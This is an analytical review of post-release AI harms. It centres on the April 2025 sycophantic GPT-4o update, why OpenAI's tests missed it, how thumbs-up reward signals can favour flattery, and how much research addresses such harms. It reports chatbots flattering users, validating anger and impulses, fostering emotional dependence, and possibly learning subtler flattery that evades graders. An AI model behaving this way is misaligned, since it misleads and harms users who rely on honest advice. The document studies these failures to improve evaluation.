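# Research on AI harms that appear after release, from sycophancy to persuasion

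## What counts as a harm that appears after release

Some harms of AI systems become apparent only after release, once many people have used the system for weeks or months. The systems discussed here are mostly chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which converse in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers test these models before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic observation of a system, its use and its effects after release.

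Much of the research on such harms concerns sycophancy, persuasion and emotional dependence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when this is unwarranted. It can involve a fact, as when a user writes that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees. Social sycophancy concerns the user's conduct, feelings or self-image, where often no fact could settle the matter. Persuasion is a change in a person's beliefs or actions caused by what a model says, whether or not anyone intended it. Emotional dependence is when a user relies on a chatbot for support and finds this hard to give up, or relies on it in place of other people.

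Sycophancy is a model behaviour that a careful reader can often find in a transcript, whereas persuasion and emotional dependence are effects on a person. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) centres its criticism of current testing on this distinction. A researcher who labels a reply as manipulative still does not know whether it changed the user's decision, and one who labels it as empathetic does not know whether it fostered dependence. Finding out requires measuring the effect on the user. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in capability tests, which show what a model can do but do not directly measure the risk it poses.

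Ibrahim and colleagues note that once experiments with people have linked a behaviour to an effect, developers can test for the behaviour alone and treat it as a proxy for the effect. Without that link, developers who measure a drop in sycophantic replies know that the model's behaviour has improved, but not whether its effect on users has changed.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, for example, how the company updated ChatGPT at the time. Engineers took a base model already trained on text and fine-tuned it on answers written by humans or existing models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote responses to a prompt and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores came from reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The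 weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

The candidate model then goes through several checks. Offline evaluations run it on fixed sets of prompts, without live users, to measure mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talk to it and judge how it feels. Safety evaluations deal mostly with harm by malicious users, but they also cover answers to questions about suicide or health. The most capable models go through further checks on cyberattacks and biological weapons. The last check is a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while the others keep the old one, and staff compare ratings and patterns of use.

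An A/B test already exposes members of the public to the model, so the line between "before" and "after" release is blurred. After a full rollout, staff watch the telemetry (records of the running system, such as logs, errors and usage) and can change the model's standing instructions or restore the previous version. The process then repeats for the next update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, in roughly its first year, so users were given several different models under the same name.

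Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that deployed products add search, document retrieval, safety filters and other components to the model, and that evaluations before release may leave these out. Outside companies that build on the same model may use few of the safeguards in the developer's own app.

### Overlooked, rare and cumulative harms

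A harm can escape this process for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

Some harms are *overlooked*, meaning that a test could have found them but nobody ran it. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it acknowledged that none of its deployment evaluations had tracked sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, since *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presented one a few weeks later that needs no live users. It put 3,027 requests for personal advice and 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum to eight models and compared their answers with those of humans. A harm is no longer overlooked once a developer adds a test for it. By October 2025, OpenAI was adding emotional reliance to its standard testing for new models.

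Other harms are *rare*, so a developer with the right test can miss them by using too few prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

*Cumulative* harms arise only from repeated use, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, or effects on a person's other relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish behaviour that looks benign in each reply but becomes worrying through repetition from behaviour that appears only after several turns. A test of single replies misses both. Other effects never appear in the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 participants. People who discussed personal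 matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact slightly lower than people with a neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so the effect did not depend on memory. OpenAI has, however, seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

That experiment required no product launch, so cumulative harms can in principle be found before release. But finding them takes time and human participants, and a developer that ships an update every few months has little time. Researchers also face ethical limits on exposing vulnerable people to a suspected harm in order to measure it.

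The classes also overlap. Dependence that develops over months in a very small share of users is both rare and cumulative, so neither a bigger set of prompts nor a short experiment is likely to catch it.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a developer examines 3,000 conversations that represent real use. The chance that all 3,000 are free of the harm is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. The test therefore has about a 26% chance of containing at least one case.

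| Conversations in the test (illustrative) | Chance of at least one case, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

At the time of the GPT-4o update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had held one conversation a week, the same hypothetical rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced 50,000 harmful conversations weekly. A test that finds no cases in 3,000 conversations is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 1 in 1,000.

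The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises every case of the harm. If the grader misses half of them, the 26% falls to about 14%. Because the harm is so rare, even a detector that classified 99% of both harmful and harmless conversations correctly would raise about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

Jones and colleagues generalise this calculation. Each query has its own "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If p₁, p₂ and so on are these probabilities for n queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Setting every p to 1 in 10,000 gives the calculation above. In practice the risk tends to be concentrated in a few queries with high probabilities, which affects whether repeating test prompts is useful. If every prompt carried the same tiny risk, a developer who ran the same 3,000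 prompts a hundred times would almost certainly see a failure. But if one prompt in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never do, running the same prompts again only reproduces the first results.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" estimates the probability of a harmful response to each query in a small test set, then extrapolates the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

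Researchers write most test prompts themselves, with particular failures in mind, so the prompts are usually not a random sample of real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes test examples that staff chose because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is better than a random sample at exposing a failure its makers anticipated, but it cannot show how often that failure occurs in real use. It may also contain no prompts relevant to a harm that nobody anticipated, in which case even a large test would miss that harm.

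OpenAI has measured part of this weakness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers took past conversations and had an unreleased model answer in place of the old one. Among categories of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, this replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A baseline of deliberately challenging prompts managed 54%, barely better than chance. These are OpenAI's own results, from its own models and traffic. According to the paper, replay still depends on sampling enough conversations and having a way to detect the misbehaviour in them. The new model also rewrites only the next reply, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains, so replay can't show how the user would have reacted or capture cumulative harms.

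### Where the definitions strain

**Warm support and social sycophancy.** Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in an interaction. A model can preserve face by flattering the user or by holding back. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on romantic advice, describes the typical result of holding back, which is that the model avoids correcting a user who is mistaken. What counts as excessive is hard to judge. One reply that Cheng and colleagues class as sycophantic tells a person whose friends have not texted back that feeling anxious is understandable, which many people would call kind. They found that models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, against 22% for humans, but this measures style, and some of that style is harmless. The Reddit posts where the forum's verdict had gone against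 the writer provide firmer evidence. Models cleared the writer in 42% of these cases on average, although the "verdict" was only the top comment.

People who read such conversations also don't fully separate warmth from flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 participants rate chatbots and found three components of perceived sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. A designer can still vary the two separately. In the three-week experiment, the chatbots had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they treated the user's views. A workable test is whether a reply, however kind, omits or distorts something the user needs to judge the situation.

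**Informing and persuading.** On the definition used here, informing is often a form of persuading. If a patient learns from a chatbot that two medicines interact and rings her pharmacist as a result, the chatbot has changed her behaviour, and she is better off for it. Persuasion becomes a harm only when it also involves something else, such as a false claim, a hidden interest, or influence that doesn't work through reasons. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues hint at the last of these. In one, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot no higher than a neutral one for practical advice and new perspectives. In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic version reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. This evidence is suggestive at most, because people don't always act on their intentions.

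**Heavy use and emotional dependence.** Telemetry records how long people use a chatbot but not what that time replaced. A programmer may talk to a chatbot all day without any attachment to it, while someone who spends twenty minutes with it each evening may have stopped calling friends. OpenAI therefore looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This standard is hard to apply. Clinicians who scored the model's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Time spent with other people is also an unreliable guide. It did not measurably change in the three-week experiment, although satisfaction with that time fell.

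### Kinds of evidence

Counts of papers, such as the 1,178 safety and reliability papers that Strauss and colleagues classified, show where researchers direct their effort, not how often a harm occurs. Experiments can establish cause because they randomly assign people to different chatbots, but they usually cover short periods in artificial settings. Developers can study usage logs on a large scale. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), Phang, Chan and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most studies of that size are first-party, meaning that the model's developer conducts them, because outsiders lack the data. Third-party researchers can instead ask users to share their own chat histories, which is called data donation, but they then have to account for who chooses to take part. Case reports follow one person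 closely and can show that a course of events is possible, but not how common it is.

Incident databases collect reports of harm across many systems. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many of them depend on voluntary reports and so over-represent incidents that attract public attention. Calculating a rate also requires dividing the number of incidents by the exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. For a commercial chatbot, the provider holds that number.

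## How a sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed its tests in April 2025

OpenAI began sending a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Within a day or two, users were posting examples of absurd praise. One had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

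Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday and a much fuller one on 2 May. The fuller account is the main source on what went wrong. The best outside check on it is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation for The New York Times, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

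### What each check measured

Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and a version that staff called HH stood out.

The offline evaluations of HH generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none tracked sycophancy. OpenAI already had a rule against it in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

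Safety evaluations focused on malicious users, so they did not look for sycophancy. When a model praises a user's bad plan, the user is not malicious and the praise breaks no rule about forbidden content. OpenAI was extending its tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but it had used these more to track progress than to block releases.

HH also did well in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. A model that flatters users successfully will score better on ratings, preferences and return visits. Because the update had also been partly trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the A/B test rewarded much the same thing as the training and was hardly an independent check on it.

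The remaining check came from experienced staff who talk to each model before launch, some of whom reported that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI maintains that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting, but they give quite different impressions of how much OpenAI knew.

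OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, a decision it has since called wrong. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a release like this one involves hundreds of signals, and thinks researchers are trained to trust a measurement over a gut feeling.

Lambert also reports that some respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He disagrees, and writes that the people who train model behaviour don't have user retention in mind. He may be right about the trainers, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. If a company builds many versions and picks the one users return to most, it can end up with a flattering model even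 if nobody intended that.

### How training on thumbs-up data can favour agreement

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

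Thumbs ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they come from the same user who wrote the prompt. If a user describes a bad plan without knowing it is bad, an honest answer is disappointing and may get a thumbs-down. Lambert cites the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when one person both writes the prompt and judges the answer. A rater with no stake in the plan would have less reason to rate an honest answer poorly.

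Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict these ratings. That model could then score any answer automatically. If it predicts higher ratings for answers that agree with the user, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to agree.

The size of this effect depends on the weight of each signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer totals 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w and the flattering answer totals 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w.

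| Weight on approval (illustrative) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | Honesty |
| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Flattery |

The two answers score equally when the weight is one third. Near that point, a small change in the weight reverses which answer training favors, even though the quality of both answers stays the same. This fits OpenAI's description of several harmless-looking changes that together made the model sycophantic.

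The tipping point also depends on the kind of question. In the example, the two answers differ by 0.3 on the main reward, as they might when the user has a fact wrong. A question about a quarrel with a friend may have no fact to check, so the gap might be only 0.05. If the flattering answer scores 0.75 on the main reward and everything else stays the same, it scores higher overall once approval has a weight of about 0.08. So a weight that is safe for factual questions can still produce social sycophancy.

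These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights. The company presents its diagnosis as an early assessment of what "may have" happened. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more certain and blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked. Only OpenAI could confirm this, by training the same model again without the thumbs signal.

The risk was familiar by then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace a warning about "sycophant models" to a researcher in 2021, and note that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Lambert points to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which people in the field often call the seminal paper on the subject.

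In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because HH would also have passed a test that counted return visits.

### How much weight the case can bear

OpenAI investigated itself and chose what to disclose, but its main admissions were embarrassing, and outside reporting supports the sequence of events. The case is therefore good evidence that a sycophantic model can get through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, expert testing and an A/B test at a large developer. It doesn't show how often this happens, and OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how four days of flattery affected users.

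The failure came to light because HH's flattery was so obvious that users recognised it at a glance and mocked it in public. A milder version might have stayed in place, and there is some evidence that one did. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had become too sycophantic, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. The company did not return to an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, which was true in comparison with HH.

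### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI publishes test results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but the public may never learn of a launch it blocks on its testers' advice.

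OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that staff scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses from the main model were 69% less common than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Unlike the tests in April, these measured sycophancy itself rather than whether users liked the responses.

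*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the serious objection that training against visible sycophancy may teach a model to flatter in ways people do not notice, which could be worse in the long run. The published scores cannot show whether this has happened. If the scoring method misses subtle flattery, training on its scores will not discourage that flattery, and a test with similar scoring will miss it too.

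Not all users welcomed the change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The commercial pressure that had made HH attractive also remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

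OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to outside software developers. According to Techzine, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it, though with 800 million weekly users that could mean several hundred thousand people. Some of them began building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

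Since then, OpenAI's published tests have moved towards longer conversations. For GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user keeps replying to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, reports the share of the model's messages in such conversations that complied with company policy.

| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
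|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of messages that broke policy tripled between June and August, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI treats this as a statistically significant decline in performance and the other differences from June as too small to count. It released the model anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses and that it would investigate the difference between the two sets of results. OpenAI had also gone ahead in April 2025 with good results from live users and a warning from another test, but this time the online experiments looked for the harmful responses themselves, and OpenAI published the warning. The online results are still only limited reassurance, because the simulated conversations are deliberately extreme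 and an online experiment may include few like them.

Scores from different system cards are hard to compare. GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm score was 91.1% in its own card and 81.6% in the August one, and OpenAI cautions that its graders and test sets change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models within a single card and reports that Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

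The August card contains no separate result for sycophancy, and the safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no heading for it. OpenAI may well still run such tests internally, but outsiders can't use these cards to see how the 2025 figures have changed. Measuring emotional reliance is not a substitute, since a model can discourage dependence and still praise a bad business plan.

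Outside researchers have found improvement too. In October 2025 a team at Stanford University and Common Sense Media judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes two later studies. One, involving researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The other, by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

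These studies concentrate on vulnerable users, and there is less evidence on everyday flattery. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked if it agreed, then put the opposite view in a fresh conversation. The first answer began "I agree with part of that" and the second "Broadly, yes". With one run of each question, the difference could easily be chance. But a researcher could repeat the test without access to OpenAI's data, using thousands of paired opinions, and count how often the answer shifts toward the user's view.

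## How research is divided between testing before release and harms after it

OpenAI missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update partly because its release process did not test for it. Published research had a similar gap. In the five years before the update, researchers at leading AI companies and universities wrote thousands of papers on generative AI, but very few dealt with flattery, persuasion or addictive design.

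*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an early survey of company research, covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It examines how companies develop systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and deliberately excludes work on reducing the risks of systems already in use. Of the 80 papers, 39% concerned better ways of training models on human judgements, and 24% concerned interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. Safety evaluations made up 11%. Delaney and colleagues define these as tests for dangerous capabilities that help a developer decide whether to release a model or keep training it.

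### Counting research on deployed systems

Strauss and colleagues measured how much research went to systems in actual use. They compared papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those by six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The journal IEEE Access published a peer-reviewed version in 2026 with the same totals and end date.

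They took most of the papers from OpenAlex, a public database of research, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has patchy coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they added papers from those companies' websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

To find papers about safety and reliability, the researchers first kept those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "testing", which removed about half. An OpenAI language model then checked the remaining papers and discarded most of them, leaving 1,178. A model also sorted these into eight categories, including alignment (making a model behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and "post-deployment risks and model traits". Each paper could go into only one category.

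Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's ten authors work at Stanford, Stanford gets 0.2 of a paper. By this measure, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI, including 438 on safety and reliability. The companies produced 1,527, including 255 on safety and reliability.

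Finally, they searched the whole collection for keywords in eight areas where they considered the risks of deployed systems high.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share also classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
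| Commerce and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

In total, 217 university papers (6% of university output) and 67 company papers (4% of company output) matched at least one area. The columns add up to slightly more, probably because some papers match two areas. The behaviour row covers sycophancy, persuasion and addictive features, but Strauss and colleagues found no paper in it on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots. They found only four papers in the whole database on the moderation and filtering that companies build around their models.

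The companies published fewer papers than the universities, but their papers were cited more. Their papers on generative AI had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the universities' papers had 78,858, an average of 22. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Company papers were also much more likely to be among the most cited 1%, even after Strauss and colleagues accounted for their topics. The companies' lead is probably larger than these totals show, because the data omit about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback.

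In the behaviour row, the six company papers had 581 citations and the sixteen university papers had 198, so other researchers cited company work more even though universities published more papers. The best-known company papers on sycophancy treat it as a product of training. One of them, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Such papers help explain why a model flatters people, but they don't show how months of flattery affect a person.

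### What the 4% measures

The 67 papers are 4% of everything the companies published on generative AI. Only 255 of their 1,527 papers were about safety and reliability, so most of the other 96% isn't safety research. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, nonetheless puts 96% of the companies' "safety" output on the pre-deployment side.

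Strauss and colleagues report how many papers in each area also counted as safety research, which allows a rough correction. Applying the shares in the last column of the table gives about 114 of 693 papers for companies and universities together, or 16%. Overlaps between areas would lower this figure a little. It is still a minority, but it is much harder to describe as near-total neglect.

The keywords also match a paper's subject, whether or not the paper studies a deployed system. A paper testing an unreleased model on financial questions would count in the finance row, while one based on interviews with people who have used a chatbot for a year could appear in none of the eight rows. Strauss and colleagues tried to separate the stages for one category, testing and evaluation. They had two language models pick out the papers that dealt substantively with issues after deployment, for example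 through telemetry or studies of users. The share was roughly 15% to 35% across the two analyses, which left many papers unclassified.

The categories also make research on sycophancy hard to count, because a test for flattery before release is pre-deployment research about a harm that people suffer afterwards. Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for papers on sycophancy and persuasion because several had ended up in the category "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" or in other categories. Counting such a paper on only one side understates the work on the other.

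Across all eight areas, universities did somewhat more than companies, mostly because of medicine, misinformation and finance. On behaviour, the two groups were nearly equal, with 16 papers from universities (0.45% of their output) and six from companies (0.39%). One more company paper would have reversed the order. Universities therefore neglected these topics about as much as companies did, even though universities don't sell chatbots.

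The company figures also mostly reflect Google's research. Strauss and colleagues counted all of it under Google DeepMind, which wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers. OpenAI, whose chatbot had hundreds of millions of users, and Meta each wrote 64. With so few papers from OpenAI, the shares are weak evidence of its own priorities.

The search for behavioural papers used a short list of terms, mainly variants of "sycophantic", "persuasive" and "addictive". It also included "reward hacking", which is when a model in training exploits a flaw in how it is scored, and which often has nothing to do with users. It did not include "companion", "emotional", "reliance" or "manipulation". The true number of papers could easily be higher, but even if the search missed two relevant papers for every one it found, the share would still be only about 1.3%.

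The most important limit of the count is that its data end in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update made sycophancy front-page news, even though it was published in a journal in 2026. It therefore excludes Cheng and colleagues' test of social sycophancy, which came from Stanford but appeared a few weeks after the update.

### Newer counts

Two later studies cover all of 2025. In one of them, *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts from the main machine learning and language processing conferences. Among about 18,000 papers in 2025, they found more than 2,000 on AI safety and only 10 on threats to people's thinking or mental health. They found none on deskilling, which means losing an ability by leaving a task to a machine. They found two papers on addiction in the proceedings from 2022 to 2025. One called for regulating highly personalised AI, and the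 other proposed a method for recommending breaks to users.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical reports and safety documents that seven major developers published between 2022 and 2025, and read the matching passages. Developers had written about discrimination and hate speech from the start and had paid growing attention to cyberattacks and weapons, but they rarely discussed dependence or deskilling. That last finding is becoming outdated, at least for OpenAI, which has since published scores for emotional reliance alongside new models.

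*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It mainly concerns the lack of research on harm to Black communities, but it also records what kind of evidence researchers used. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, a second model from another company reclassified samples, and one of the study's researchers judged the cases where the two disagreed. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. The study classed research on discrimination, privacy and similar harms separately, as ethics.

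| Evidence or method | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

These percentages are more relevant to the gap than the 4%, because they cover researchers' methods as well as their topics. In six years, about 24 safety papers at these conferences studied people, compared with more than 400 ethics papers, and about 17 safety papers drew on deployed systems. Most of the ethics research concerned fairness and privacy, so it does little to fill the gap on sycophancy or dependence, but it shows that research with human participants can be accepted at these conferences.

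The two counts also depend heavily on their definitions of safety research. For 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard classed about 12% of papers as safety research, while Silva classed 6.4%, although many of the conferences were the same. Chalkidis and Søgaard included work on toxic language and fairness. Silva used a narrower definition focused on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.

Neither study counts papers on sycophancy or persuasion separately, so neither shows whether the GPT-4o episode drew researchers to those subjects. Researchers also submit work to these conferences months in advance, so much of the 2025 research predates the episode.

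Neither study covers psychology and medical journals or CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, though one would expect to find research on users there. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a CHI survey on how generative AI affects critical thinking at work and a marketing journal article on friendship apps and addiction, but their count of conference papers would include neither. The low numbers are therefore good evidence that machine-learning researchers seldom study users, but weaker evidence that hardly anyone does.

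### Why these harms attracted little research

Strauss and colleagues blame this division on commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They argue that researchers with that concern see danger in the model itself and so give less attention to the product and its users.

Silva's figures cast some doubt on the second explanation, that worry about catastrophe displaced other work. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risks, deception by models, or methods of controlling a model that might be untrustworthy, which is fewer than that explanation would lead one to expect. Another 72% were about interpretability, attacks on models' safeguards, or alignment training. Some of that work aims to prevent catastrophe in the long run, and developers publish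 many dangerous-capability tests in system cards, which Silva did not count. Even so, few papers at these conferences directly studied either catastrophic risks or effects on users.

Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation either, because universities produced the same small share of behavioural papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several other causes, though they note that their list is based largely on their own perception. Companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers. Researchers prefer problems where they can expect quick progress and a publication. Academics often follow the subjects that companies have chosen. Dependence is also hard to recognise early because it develops over many conversations, while a toxic sentence is visible in a transcript.

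Practical barriers fit the evidence well as an explanation for emotional dependence, because studying it takes time and human participants. They fit sycophancy less well, because researchers can test for flattery without live users. Habit and the choice of fashionable subjects probably mattered more for sycophancy.

### What developers and outsiders report about the same models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and compared them with 248 sources from after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Unlike a count of papers, the developers' reports can show which tests accompany an actual product.

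Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source scored 0 if it never mentioned the subject, 1 if it gave a vague assurance, 2 if it reported a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to interpret the result.

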